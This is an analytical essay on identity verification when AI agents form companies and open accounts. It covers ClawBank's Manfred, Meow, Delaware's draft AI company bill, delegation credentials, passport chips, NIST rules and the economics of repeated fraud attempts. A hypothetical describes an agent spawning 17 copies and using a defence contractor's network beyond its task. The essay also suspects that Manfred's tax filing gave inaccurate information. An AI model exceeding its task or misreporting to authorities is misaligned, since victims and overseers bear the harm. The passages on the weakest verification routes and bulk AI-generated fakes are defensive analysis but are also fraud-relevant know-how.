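On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its AI agent Manfred had formed a US company without direct instruction. According to JBizNews, the announcement on X cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, adds that Manfred filled in Form SS-4, the application for a company's federal tax number, and received the number within seconds. Manfred also opened an insured bank account in the company's name.

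BlockEden.xyz emphasises that no human signed the founding documents. But the same post explains that Form SS-4 requires a "responsible party", a natural person with a taxpayer number who ultimately controls the company. Either the form named a human, in which case the tax authority's records don't show Manfred as the controller, or somebody's software gave the government inaccurate information. The bank account raises a similar problem, because Manfred has no passport and a US bank has to identify an individual who runs the company.

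Nobody seems to have published the name of the responsible party or of the person whose identity the bank checked. Conder is probably both, but that is a guess. ClawBank said only that the company operates within existing US frameworks, which BlockEden.xyz calls "studiously ambiguous" wording. It is also unclear whether the bank account or the company came first. JBizNews reports that Manfred's April manifesto mentioned a bank account before Manfred registered the Ohio company. If so, the account presumably belonged to someone else at first.

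BlockEden.xyz also worried that the company would have no human owner to report under the Corporate Transparency Act, but FinCEN had exempted domestic companies from this requirement more than a year earlier.

Most likely, an AI agent completed forms that a human was entitled to complete, using that human's details where required. This is impressive office work, but it doesn't show that a bank or the tax authority accepted software as a person. The tax number is particularly weak evidence because it was issued in a few seconds, too quickly for anyone to have investigated who controlled the company.

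ClawBank later had two incorporated AI agents negotiate and sign a contract for a logo. Conder had told the agents to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, but said the deal was not a scripted demo, according to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*. The contract may well be valid, since the law doesn't require a human to review the terms. But ClawBank's software was on both sides, so the deal didn't show who would pay if the logo never arrived, which a stranger would want to know.

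### One identity check, then software

Other services are more open about the human involved. Meow, a San Francisco startup, lets an AI agent form a company, obtain a tax number, open a business account and send payments. Meow's guide, *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, says the identity check is the one step that requires a human, "by design, not by limitation". This contradicts the Miami Herald, which wrote that banks had always wanted a human to sign and that "That lock just came off." The agent signs up with an email address, reads the passcode from the inbox and starts the check through Plaid, a financial data company, and the human then completes it.

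*Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026), a post on Meow's website, describes forming a Delaware company, opening an account, issuing a card and sending an invoice within one conversation with the AI model Claude. Founders abroad can also use the service. Meow's *Founder Identity Verification* explains that a partner bank decides whether a passport and an address check are enough for someone without a US taxpayer number, and that they usually are. Everything the AI agent then does for the company depends on how well one remote check can tell a real passport holder from a forger.

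A listing on ClawHub, a site for add-ons to AI agents, describes a cheaper service called Clawprint. A human "sponsor" legally owns a Wyoming company, whose operating agreement (its internal contract) delegates authority to the AI agent. Formation costs about $150 and takes three to ten days. The sponsor verifies their identity "via email", which is poor evidence that a human is involved if the agent can read the inbox, as it can in Meow's process. ClawHub has flagged the listing for suspicious patterns, so the listing is better evidence that people are trying to sell this arrangement than that it works.

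| | ClawBank's Manfred | Meow | Clawprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human behind the company | Not disclosed | Beneficial owner | "Sponsor", who is the legal owner |
| How the human proves identity | Not disclosed | Check through Plaid, then the partner bank's review | By email |
| Source of the account | ClawBank's announcement | Meow's own guides, and press reports | A listing that its host has flagged |

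After the check, the human may have very little to do. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* recommends a separate company for each AI agent, all owned by the operator's parent company. Forming one takes about 15 minutes. Meow's customers can require human approval for payments above a set limit, and The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* notes that a business with many payments can raise the limit to reduce the number of approvals.

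A bank that holds a hundred of these accounts at least knows who owns them, which is much better than holding a hundred accounts in the names of nominees. But the identity check doesn't show whether the owner has looked at any of them since.

### A company with no human at all

Meow and Clawprint both need a human owner. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a US limited liability company (LLC) might not need one. The argument goes like this:

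1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the term for an owner.
2. They adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. They leave the company, and nobody replaces them.

The company would have no members, but its operating agreement would remain in force, and it could still own property and make contracts. The argument depends on the freedom LLC statutes give founders over how to run a company. Under the uniform LLC act, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, but Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change.

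John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, made a related argument in a 2023 *Science* essay. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) restate it in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, claiming that several states have no law clearly ruling out a company that an AI agent runs without any human in charge.

That is a weaker claim than saying the law allows it. A judge might well doubt that legislators who adopted a 90-day rule meant to let a company last forever without an owner. The company would also struggle in practice, because it could not name an individual to a bank or on Form SS-4. It might keep an account its founder had opened, at least until the bank asked who was now in charge.

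Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay's co-author, had earlier told the state's AI commission that AI probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's corporate governance policies (Government Technology). This doesn't refute Bayern's argument, in which a human founds the company. But a fraudster has little reason to try an untested scheme when hiring a nominee costs a few hundred pounds.

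### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware may allow something less extreme. By the end of 2025, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) had a subcommittee working on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state suspends some of its rules. The resulting draft bill dated 2 June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which an AI agent would manage.

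The draft makes the manager "an agent of the AIC", so software would become a legal agent for this one kind of company. It also presumes that the AI agent knows any fact it can derive from its training and intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Someone suing over a false statement could therefore rely on these presumptions instead of having to prove the program's knowledge or intent.

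Bayern's company without members would not qualify. An AIC must have exactly one member and dissolves if it has none. But the member doesn't have to be a human, and during the trial it apparently couldn't be one, because only an "entity" formed in Delaware can apply and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals. The rules on naming people are as follows:

| Who | What they must give | Who receives it |
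|---|---|---|
| The member, such as a Delaware LLC | Name, and contact details for anyone dealing with the AIC | The public gets the name, and business partners get both |
| Whoever signs the formation certificate | Name and capacity | The state, in the filing |
| The "member representative", an individual who acts for the member | Name and contact details | The registered agent |
| The applicant's contact person and key staff | Contact details for the contact person, and any criminal or regulatory record | The committee running the trial, in confidence |
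| The member's beneficial owners | No specific requirement | |

As drafted, the member could be an LLC whose owners don't appear in any public record. The committee could still ask about owners, since it may add questions to the application form, and the Secretary of State could make rules on how registered agents verify the people they deal with. The draft stops one AIC from being the member of another, but it doesn't seem to stop an ordinary company owned by an AIC from being the member.

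The limits on what an AIC may do are stricter. Each test can last up to 24 months, and the programme ends after 30. An AIC can't be a bank. The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount that it must hold in cash or similar assets, and its total assets must exceed its debts by more than that amount. The AI agent must document every action in a signed record. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose that the state doesn't endorse it and say when the test will end. It may deal only with a "counterparty", which the draft again defines as an entity. A builder who trades through a company could buy a plot from an AIC, but a private buyer apparently couldn't.

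If the AIC has enough capital, the member isn't liable for its debts unless the member used it for fraud or to wilfully break the law, or knew or should have known that it was operating outside its stated purpose. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that this arrangement gives the law "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach", and that the activity will otherwise move offshore. Both have an interest in the plan. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework, and the Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its ten voting members and administer the programme. Rejected applicants would have no right to appeal.

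Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet" (the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films) from liability. The post also mentions that Ann Lipton, writing on a business law blog, doubts the protection would work, which would lessen Jenkins's concern if she is right.

A sale of land would also expose a gap in the draft. The AI agent manages the company but can't acknowledge a deed. Membership alone doesn't make the member the company's agent, and the member representative acts for the member. The AIC would therefore have to appoint a human to appear before the notary, and the builder would want proof that the AI agent had made the appointment.

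According to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, the proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026 and nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Quinn also raises the point that many of the programme's records would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The local news site Spotlight Delaware, which Jenkins quoted in July, thought legislators were likely to introduce the bill in 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about the proposal (TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026)).

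### Which person, and which AI agent

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification ties an AI agent's act to a human principal. Thick identification sorts AI agents into stable, separate units, each with its own coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved.

In their example, set in 2030, someone lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection, and it starts 17 copies of itself, which consult several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Thin identification leads to the people who started the software and might have prevented the harm. Thick identification requires working out which programs made the decision, and some of them no longer exist.

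Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents. An act legally counts as the company's only if it carries a secure digital certificate. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass narrower permissions to other AI agents. Because AI agents need money and computing power, Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to share control only with AI agents that have the same goals. They expect badly organised A-corps to waste their resources and fail, and the survivors to behave like single, stable actors.

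That is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. The thin part of the proposal looks more practical. It is also stricter than Delaware's draft, which lets a company own an AIC and doesn't say who must own that company. But an identifiable human owner can still be a nominee for someone else.

The builder mostly needs thin identification. It makes little difference which copy of a model wrote the emails, as long as somebody answers for the sale. Thick identification would help more if an AI agent harmed many people while working for several companies, because someone would need to recognise that the same agent was involved each time.

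A register of AI agents could help with either task, depending on what it lists. Delaware's registration number would lead to the company responsible for a test. It wouldn't show which software the builder had dealt with, because the member could change the AI agent's "structure, abilities, and training" without updating the public certificate. An impostor could also copy a real number into an email, so the builder would need a way to check that the sender was entitled to use it.

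### Lending an AI agent limited authority

A delegation credential is a signed digital statement in which an identified person authorises a particular AI agent to do particular things. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues proposed one version that extends OAuth, the standard that lets people give one app limited access to their account in another. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. Buyers sign "mandates", which can set conditions in advance for a purchase they won't be present to approve. The certificates that Arbel and colleagues proposed in 2026 would work similarly inside a company.

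For the Virginia plot, a delegation credential might work like this:

1. A bank or another trusted organisation verifies the director's identity and ties it to a digital signing key that the director controls.
2. The director signs a statement that identifies the AI agent by its own key and sets a scope, a limit and an expiry date. For example, the AI agent may negotiate the sale of this plot for at least $90,000 and spend up to $2,000 on fees until 31 January.
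3. The AI agent sends the statement to the builder, and signs a new message with its key to prove that it is the one the director named.
4. The builder's software checks the signatures, the organisation that vouched for the director, the expiry date, and whether the proposed deal is within the scope.
5. The software also asks an online service whether the director has revoked the statement.

The builder would then have good evidence that the director, or someone with the director's key, had authorised this sale. None of the papers in the original email provided that evidence. By contrast, anyone who knows a company's Companies House filing code can use it.

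The credential can't give the AI agent more authority than the director has. If the company needs a second director's consent to sell land, the builder still has to ask for it.

### An AI agent that goes too far

Suppose the AI agent agrees to sell for $70,000. If the builder's software checks the limit on the agent's authority, it will reject the deal. If the builder has seen the limit and goes ahead anyway, the builder will find it hard to argue later that the agent appeared to have authority.

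This works because $70,000 is plainly less than $90,000. The builder's software could not check an instruction to "get a good price." Spending limits can also fail when several firms check them separately. If the director's limit is $2,000 per payment and the AI agent pays 50 different firms, each firm sees a valid request, but the total is $100,000. The bank is probably in the best position to keep a running total, if all the payments go through one account.

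An AI agent can also make a bad sale while staying within its scope. It might accept $90,000 the day after somebody else offered $120,000, or believe a buyer's false claim about the condition of the land. The sale would pass every check, and the company would probably have to honour the contract. The limits reduce how much a mistake can cost, but they don't improve the agent's judgment.

### A copied key

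If someone copies the AI agent's key, they can sign messages as the agent does, and the builder's software will accept them. The thief is bound by the same scope, limit and expiry date as the agent. With a limit of $2,000 a day across all payments, a theft that goes unnoticed for ten days could cost $20,000. If the credential expired after one day and the director had to approve each new one, the loss could be closer to $2,000. But a director who has to approve a new credential every morning may soon stop reading it, or let software approve it.

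Automatic approval is risky because the software needs access to the director's key. Anyone who copies that key can issue new credentials with whatever limits they choose, which makes stealing it much worse than stealing the AI agent's key.

Revocation helps only after someone notices the theft, and only if the other side checks whether the credential has been revoked. The builder's software also needs a rule for when the online service is down. Accepting the credential anyway could let the thief use it, while refusing it delays legitimate sales.

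Even with the AI agent's key, the thief couldn't sign the deed, because the director still has to appear before a notary. But the thief could agree on a price and give the builder a different bank account for the deposit. The director could guard against this by including the company's account details in the signed statement, so the builder's software would reject any other account.

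## Credentials signed by their issuer

A signed credential is identity data that carries its issuer's cryptographic signature, so a checker can verify it without judging how a document looks. Passport offices and licensing agencies protect identity data this way. A signature protects the director's AI agent in much the same way. A thief who wants to pose as the agent has to copy its key, because skill with words or pictures won't produce its signature.

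### How a signature works

The issuer has two matching keys, which are large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign data, the issuer's software reduces it to a hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data.

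A example with small numbers shows how RSA, the oldest widely used scheme, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash is 4. The issuer raises 4 to the power of 7 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The checker raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone changes the name and the hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. In this example anyone can work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. A real RSA key uses a number more than 600 digits long, which no known method can practically factor with an ordinary computer.

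Better image generation doesn't help someone forge an issuer's signature, because the signature depends on the data and the issuer's key. Even a perfect picture of a passport's photo page normally doesn't contain the chip's signature.

The checker still has to know that the public key belongs to the passport office. Each country uses a master key to certify the keys that sign its passports, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets passport standards, runs a directory that helps checkers obtain these keys. A forger can also copy a genuine credential along with its signature, so the checker needs another test to rule that out.

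### Reading a passport chip with a phone

The builder's scan of the director's passport is no use for this, but British passports have had chips since 2006. A title company could ask the director to hold the passport against a phone. The check would go roughly as follows:

1. The phone photographs the machine-readable zone and uses the document number, date of birth and expiry date to open an encrypted connection to the chip. This makes it hard for strangers to read a closed passport in somebody's bag.
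2. The phone reads the holder's details, the portrait and a signed list of hashes.
3. The company's software recalculates the hashes, checks the signature on the list, and traces the signing key back to the country's master key.
4. The software sends the chip a random number. The chip answers using a secret key that never leaves it, and the software checks the answer against a public key in the signed data.
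5. The software compares the portrait from the chip with a live picture of the applicant.

Checking the signature, which passport standards call passive authentication, proves that the data is authentic, but a copy of the data on another chip would also pass. The random-number test (active authentication or chip authentication, depending on the version) proves that the chip is not a copy, because copying the data doesn't copy the secret key. The international standard makes this test optional, so some genuine passports can't pass it, and a checker who accepts passports without it risks accepting a copy.

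Neither test shows who is holding the passport. NIST, the US standards agency, points out in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) that a passport chip, unlike a phone, can't be unlocked by its holder, so the checker must verify the holder separately, for instance by comparing faces. The signed portrait helps because a forger can't replace it, but a lookalike or a convincing face swap may still get through. The chip also can't show whether the owner has reported the passport stolen.

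### A driving licence on a phone

A mobile driving licence is a signed credential in a phone app. The licensing agency signs a list of hashes, one for each item of data, together with a public key whose matching private key stays in the phone's secure hardware. The holder unlocks the licence, sees which items the checker wants and approves them. The phone then sends those items and uses the private key to sign a message for that session, which proves the licence hasn't been copied to another phone.

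A signed credential doesn't show who unlocked the phone it is stored on. The phone may be stolen or lent, and many people know their spouse's passcode. At the middle of its three assurance levels, NIST accepts possession of the credential and a successful unlocking without a face comparison, so a thief with the phone and the passcode would pass. At the highest level, somebody has to compare the applicant's face or another biometric with the evidence.

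The agency also has to put the licence on the right person's phone. If people can enrol from home, the agency may rely on pictures of the plastic card and a selfie, much as a bank does, though it also has a stored portrait of the real driver to compare with the selfie. If a fraudster gets through, the agency's signature will still pass every later check.

### A notary's digital certificate

When an online notary signs a finished deed, the notary's software signs a hash of the file. The attached certificate, signed by a certification company, links the public key to the notary's name. Anyone who opens the original file can then see whether it has changed since it was signed. The builder should also check who issued the certificate, because anyone can make one in a notary's name and sign it themselves.

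A valid digital signature on a deed is good evidence that the file is the one somebody signed with the notary's key, but not that the notary identified the signer properly, or even that the notary was the person using the key. Deeds also matter for much longer than certificates last, so a deed needs a trustworthy record of when the notary signed it. Without that record, a buyer thirty years later can't tell whether the certificate was valid at the time.

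### Genuine credentials, wrong people

Signatures protect data only after the issuer signs it, so they also preserve the issuer's mistakes. A passport office may accept a false birth certificate, or a photograph that blends two faces closely enough to match both people. With signed credentials, forgers therefore have to deceive one issuer instead of thousands of banks, which is an improvement as long as the issuer is more careful than the banks.

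A compromised issuer is worse, because someone who steals its private key, or bribes an official who can use it, can produce credentials that no checker can distinguish from genuine ones. Checkers can stop trusting the key once the issuer discovers the compromise, but they will then also reject every honest holder whose credential depends on it.

The signature also can't prevent a relayed session, in which a fraudster passes messages between the checker and a genuine credential elsewhere. Das and colleagues list this as a weakness even of real chips. The person holding the passport may be an accomplice, or a victim who thinks they are proving their identity for a job. A mobile licence can offer some protection by showing the holder who is asking and making the answer valid only for that checker. With a passport, the checker mostly has to rely on the live face comparison.

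A willing nominee needs none of these tricks, and neither does someone who signs under threat.

### How many people have one

Most countries now issue passports with chips, though many people don't own a passport. More than a dozen US states, including Arizona, California and Maryland, issue mobile driving licences, normally alongside the plastic card. A checker who accepted only mobile licences would turn away most American drivers.

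The European Union has the most ambitious plan, which requires each member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds signed versions of identity cards, licences and other records. According to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), countries had 24 months to offer the wallet, starting on 24 December 2024, when the first detailed rules entered into force.

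Few EU countries will meet the wallet deadline. According to a September headline in Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026), 24 of the 27 members will miss it. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said in early December that practically no country would meet it. Certification is one obstacle. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened a consultation on a draft certification scheme only in April 2026, according to the EU website Interoperable Europe. ENISA wrote that no wallet had been "deployed or certified" in early 2026, as quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*.

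### What NIST requires at each level

The NIST guidelines, SP 800-63-4, are written for US federal agencies and the identity services they use. They don't bind notaries or banks, but they are the clearest official statement of what a good check involves. NIST grades evidence as "fair", "strong" or "superior". A bank account can count as fair. Only superior evidence must carry the issuer's digital signature, and its issuer must have met the person in an attended session.

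| Level | Where the check happens | Evidence | Connecting the applicant to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remotely or on site | One piece of any grade | A face comparison, a login to a related account, or a code sent to a confirmed address |
| 2 | Remotely or on site | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Similar methods with stricter rules, for every piece in a remote check |
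| 3 | On site, with a trained agent | Same as level 2 | A face or other biometric comparison, and the service keeps a biometric sample |

NIST bans knowledge-based authentication (KBA) for verifying identity at any level, though a service may still use it as one signal of fraud. Virginia's online notaries can use a KBA quiz as one of their two checks.

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* sets rules on injection attacks for every remote check that relies on pictures or video. The service running the check must look for signs of a virtual camera or a tampered phone and analyse what it receives for manipulation. In a live video session, its staff must also make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. NIST recommends but does not require verifying the camera or device itself, and it acknowledges that liveness checks can't stop every injection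 attack.

Software that judges pictures of documents is allowed to wrongly accept up to 10% of forgeries and wrongly reject up to 10% of genuine documents. The general-purpose AI models that Das and colleagues tested would not meet this standard. Even so, 10% is a generous limit for a system that a fraudster can try repeatedly. The limit doesn't apply to cryptographic checks, which a forger without the key has practically no chance of passing.

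Services must also check death records, which might have stopped the Hallandale Beach sale before anyone had to judge a video.

### The weakest accepted route

A level 2 identity can depend on a signature or on two photographed documents, and someone told only the level can't know which. NIST allows a service to treat superior evidence as merely strong when it can't verify the signature. If a passport's chip doesn't respond, the applicant can present a photograph of the passport together with a second document. This helps people whose chips are broken, but it also gives someone who printed a fake passport a way to avoid the signature check.

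An attacker will choose whichever accepted route is easiest. Suppose 100,000 honest people and 1,000 forgers apply to a bank whose photo check has both of NIST's maximum error rates, 10% each way. The bank then adds chip reading, and 95% of honest customers use it without trouble. All of the forgers stay with photographs:

| | Everyone uses photographs | 95% of honest applicants use chips |
|---|---|---|
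| Honest applicants on the photo route | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Honest applicants rejected | 10,000 | 500 |
| Forgers rejected | 900 | 900 |
| Forgers accepted | 100 | 100 |
| Forgers as a share of rejections | 8% | 64% |

The chips haven't stopped any forgers, but they have reduced the number of people the bank has to examine from 101,000 to 6,000, and most of those it rejects are now forgers. With so few left, the bank could have a trained person check each one or send them to a counter. A bank that adds chip reading but doesn't change its photo check mainly gains convenience.

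The objection to dropping photographs altogether is that it would exclude people who have no passport or modern phone. They are often people who already struggle to open an account, such as the elderly, the homeless and recent victims of identity theft. Supporters usually reply that a fallback needn't be weak. NIST provides for "trusted referees", specially trained staff who can decide difficult cases, and lets another verified person vouch for an applicant. A service can also confirm a licence's details with the agency that issued it.

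Each of these costs more than looking at a picture, so there will be pressure to skimp. NIST requires all of a service's options to provide "comparable assurance in aggregate", which is the right principle but hard to measure. A more practical rule requires services that offer several routes at level 2 to record which one the applicant took and make that record available to whoever relies on the result. For a $90,000 sale, a title company could then accept the signature route and ask applicants who took another route for more evidence.

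Europe will face the same problem once its wallets arrive, because using one is voluntary. A bank that falls back on a remote document check, as AMLA's February draft allowed, can't easily prove that an applicant who claims to have no electronic identity is lying.

People who lose their phones need a way to recover their mobile licences. If the agency reissues a licence after a weaker check than the first, a fraudster can also get around the credential by posing as someone who has lost their phone. Even a bank that offers no weak way to prove identity protects only itself, since the impostor selling the Virginia plot can open an account elsewhere.

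### Privacy and personhood credentials

Critics make two good privacy arguments against signed credentials. The first is that if proving your identity takes two seconds, websites that never needed your name may start asking for it. The second is that signatures make tracking possible. A signature is a unique string of digits, so two companies that compare their records can recognise the same credential even if the holder revealed no name to either.

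Technical measures can limit what a credential reveals about its holder. A mobile licence can prove that its holder is over 21 without giving an address, and an app can hold many separately signed copies of a credential and use each one once. Newer methods can prove that a valid signature exists without showing it. These measures help a customer in a bar more than a customer in a bank, because the law requires banks to identify their customers.

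Personhood credentials take privacy much further by showing that an online account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed them in a 2024 paper. An issuer checks that someone is a distinct human and gives them one credential. When the holder joins a website, their software proves that they have a valid credential and generates a pseudonym for that site. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym there, so the site can limit each person to one account. Pseudonyms for different sites are unrelated, so sites can't use them to link a person's accounts.

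A limit of one company per credential would directly reduce volume. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies run through 400 signers, the organiser would have to find another 600 people. An AI agent would not gain extra credentials by starting more copies of itself. The limit's effect depends on the issuers, because someone who can get a credential from three of them counts as three people.

But a personhood credential doesn't identify an accountable principal, and isn't meant to. If the builder's money disappeared, the builder would know only that the seller was a human being with a certain pseudonym, which a website could ban but the builder couldn't easily sue. The holder may also have sold or lent the credential. Letting the issuer reveal names on a court's order would restore some accountability, but it would also remove the anonymity that was the reason for the credential.

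### If the signatures themselves weaken

All of this assumes that nobody can work out a private key from a public one, and that assumption came into doubt in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US security agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery "new" and "valid" but wouldn't name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

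The US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive systems which algorithms to look for and replace. The engineer Filippo Valsorda offers the best available guess at what was discovered in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He infers from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the very common P-256, are broken or much weaker than people thought. Elliptic curves are an alternative to RSA with much shorter keys. RSA and a larger curve, P-384, seem usable as stopgaps. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the advisory in a similar way in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). Neither Valsorda nor Bellovin has seen the discovery, and no agency has confirmed the inference.

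If it is right, it matters a good deal for identity documents:

| Credential | Usual signature scheme | How fast issuers can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Passport chip | RSA or elliptic curves of various sizes, depending on the country | Up to ten years, as passports expire |
| Mobile driving licence | Elliptic curves, often P-256 | Quickly over the internet, once phones and checkers support a new scheme |
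| Notary's certificate | Usually RSA | A few years at most, but deeds already signed keep their old signatures |

Someone who could derive a passport office's private key could sign invented passports without a theft that the office might detect. Issuing new passports with stronger signatures wouldn't solve this by itself, because checkers would still accept the old key. Valsorda makes the general point that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable key is still trusted. But if a country told checkers to stop trusting a key, everyone whose passport depended on it would lose the chip check, possibly for years, and would have to go back to sending photographs.

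Old deeds have a related problem. If the signatures on them became forgeable in 2040, someone could produce a deed that appeared to date from 2026. A dated copy at the recording office would then be better evidence than the signature.

For now, fraudsters have far easier methods. Whitehouse told reporters that there was no immediate threat and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. His agency has kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move to post-quantum cryptography (schemes designed to resist quantum computers) by the end of 2030. He also said that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but that figure covers encrypted connections, not the signatures in passports.

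NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards, after assessing a separate theoretical attack that Anthropic had published that week. This is reassuring about the standards issuers should move to, but it doesn't cover the older schemes in today's documents. NIST urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the move away from those schemes. A passport office that signs ten-year passports with a weak curve until 2030 will have those passports in circulation until 2040.

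## Delay, notice, liability and the cost of repeated attempts

Some controls work even when nobody recognises a false identity. An office can make each attempt more expensive, write to the real owner, hold the money for a few days, or make whoever checked the identity pay for mistakes. These controls matter more now that an AI agent can try again at almost no cost.

### What an attempt is worth

If an attempt to open a false account succeeds with probability p, is worth V to the fraudster when it succeeds, and costs c either way, it earns pV − c on average. In a hypothetical example, 2% of attempts succeed and each success is worth $500, so the average attempt brings in $10 before costs. A fraudster who pays $15 to have each application prepared loses an average of $5 per attempt. If an AI agent produces the same forgery for $1, the fraudster gains an average of $9 per attempt.

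| Cost of an attempt | Average result, $500 account | Average result, $90,000 plot |
|---|---|---|
| $15, by hand | −$5 | +$1,785 |
| $1, with an AI agent | +$9 | +$1,799 |
| $101, with an AI agent and a required visit costing $100 | −$91 | +$1,699 |

Requiring a visit makes the small fraud unprofitable again but hardly reduces the profit from the large one. Someone selling a stolen plot is more likely to worry about being arrested at the counter than about the expense of the visit, and the formula doesn't include the risk of arrest. A visit also limits the number of attempts, since an AI agent can't attend and a hired person can reach only a few offices in a day.

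When attempts cost less, a fraudster can also afford more of them. If each attempt independently passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 2% pass rate, a fraudster with $100 can make six attempts at $15 each, with an 11% chance of at least one success, or 100 attempts at $1 each, with an 87% chance. Halving the pass rate to 1% would only reduce the 87% to 63%.

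Frank on Fraud's *New AI Bots Are Breaking KYC Checks At Industrial Scale* relays a warning from Bulatov, a vendor, that fraudsters already exploit these odds by using AI bots to submit fakes in bulk. The post gives no count of accounts opened this way.

### Colorado's one-dollar companies

Colorado offers a rough test of how the cost of an attempt affects fraud. In 2022 and 2023, the state cut the fee for forming a company from $50 to $1 to help businesses recover from the pandemic. During the discount, one man made 15,433 fraudulent filings, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser cracks down on bogus business filings* (2024). He listed a home in Northglenn as the companies' address without the owner's or resident's permission, and sold some of the companies.

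At the normal price, those filings would have cost about $772,000. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he denied the allegations and agreed to pay $75,000, or about $5 per filing. BusinessDen reported that state officials believed he had formed more than a tenth of the 155,000 companies created in one 11-month period.

Restoring the $50 fee didn't end mass filing. Westword's *Colorado home addresses are being used to register thousands of fake businesses* reported in July 2026 that an entity called Yufeng Services had formed more than 6,400 companies since 1 April, as many as 300 a day, and that dozens of people had complained about the use of their home addresses. At $50 per company, the fees would have come to about $320,000, so whoever paid them evidently thinks the companies are worth more than that. Nobody has proved in court that these companies are fraudulent.

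The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser launches crackdown on fraudulent Colorado businesses* (2026) suggests why. In lawsuits filed in May, the state alleges that fraudsters used Colorado registrations and certificates of "good standing" to win the trust of victims, one of whom lost more than $100,000. If one company can bring in that much, a $50 fee is a minor expense. One of Yufeng's companies is called YRTYTDKUFYGS LLC, so these schemes apparently didn't need good paperwork.

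In 2023, Tax Policy Associates argued that raising the UK's fee for forming a company from £12 to £120 would deter no genuine business but would hurt some large-scale frauds. The fee is now £100. Colorado's experience suggests that this will stop few people except those who need companies to be almost free. A reader of the article suggested a deposit of about £1,000, with most of it returned once the founder confirmed the company's address or filed its first accounts. A deposit would deter someone forming thousands of companies much more, but some honest founders don't have £1,000 to spare.

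### Linking one attempt to the next

The 87% figure is based on the assumption that a refusal has no effect on later attempts. That assumption fails if the bank recognises the same face, device or source of funds when the fraudster comes back.

Suppose each attempt passes with probability p, and after each refusal the bank has a probability d of linking and blocking everything else the fraudster sends. The chance of ever getting through, with unlimited attempts, is then p / (p + (1 − p)d). With a pass rate of 2%, this is 67% if the bank makes the link after 1% of refusals, 17% after 10%, and 4% after half. Linking can therefore stop more fraud than a better forgery detector, even though it doesn't make any single fake easier to spot.

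How well linking repeated attempts works depends on what the fraudster has to reuse. A new AI-generated face costs almost nothing, but an impostor who has to appear in person must use the same face each time. Replacing a phone costs more than replacing a picture, and a fraudster who wants to be paid needs somewhere to receive the money. Linking also fails when a fraudster spreads the attempts over many banks, unless the banks share information. But if they do, an honest person whom one bank wrongly links to a fraud, perhaps through a family phone, may be turned away by every bank.

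Attempts can also fail to be independent because a program may give the same result every time it sees the same forged design. If it misses one design in 50 and always catches the rest, sending it 100 copies of one design gives a 2% chance of success, not the 87% expected if the attempts were independent. But a fraudster who tries many designs will probably find one that works and can then use it repeatedly. Banks therefore need to recheck accepted applications when they discover a new kind of forgery.

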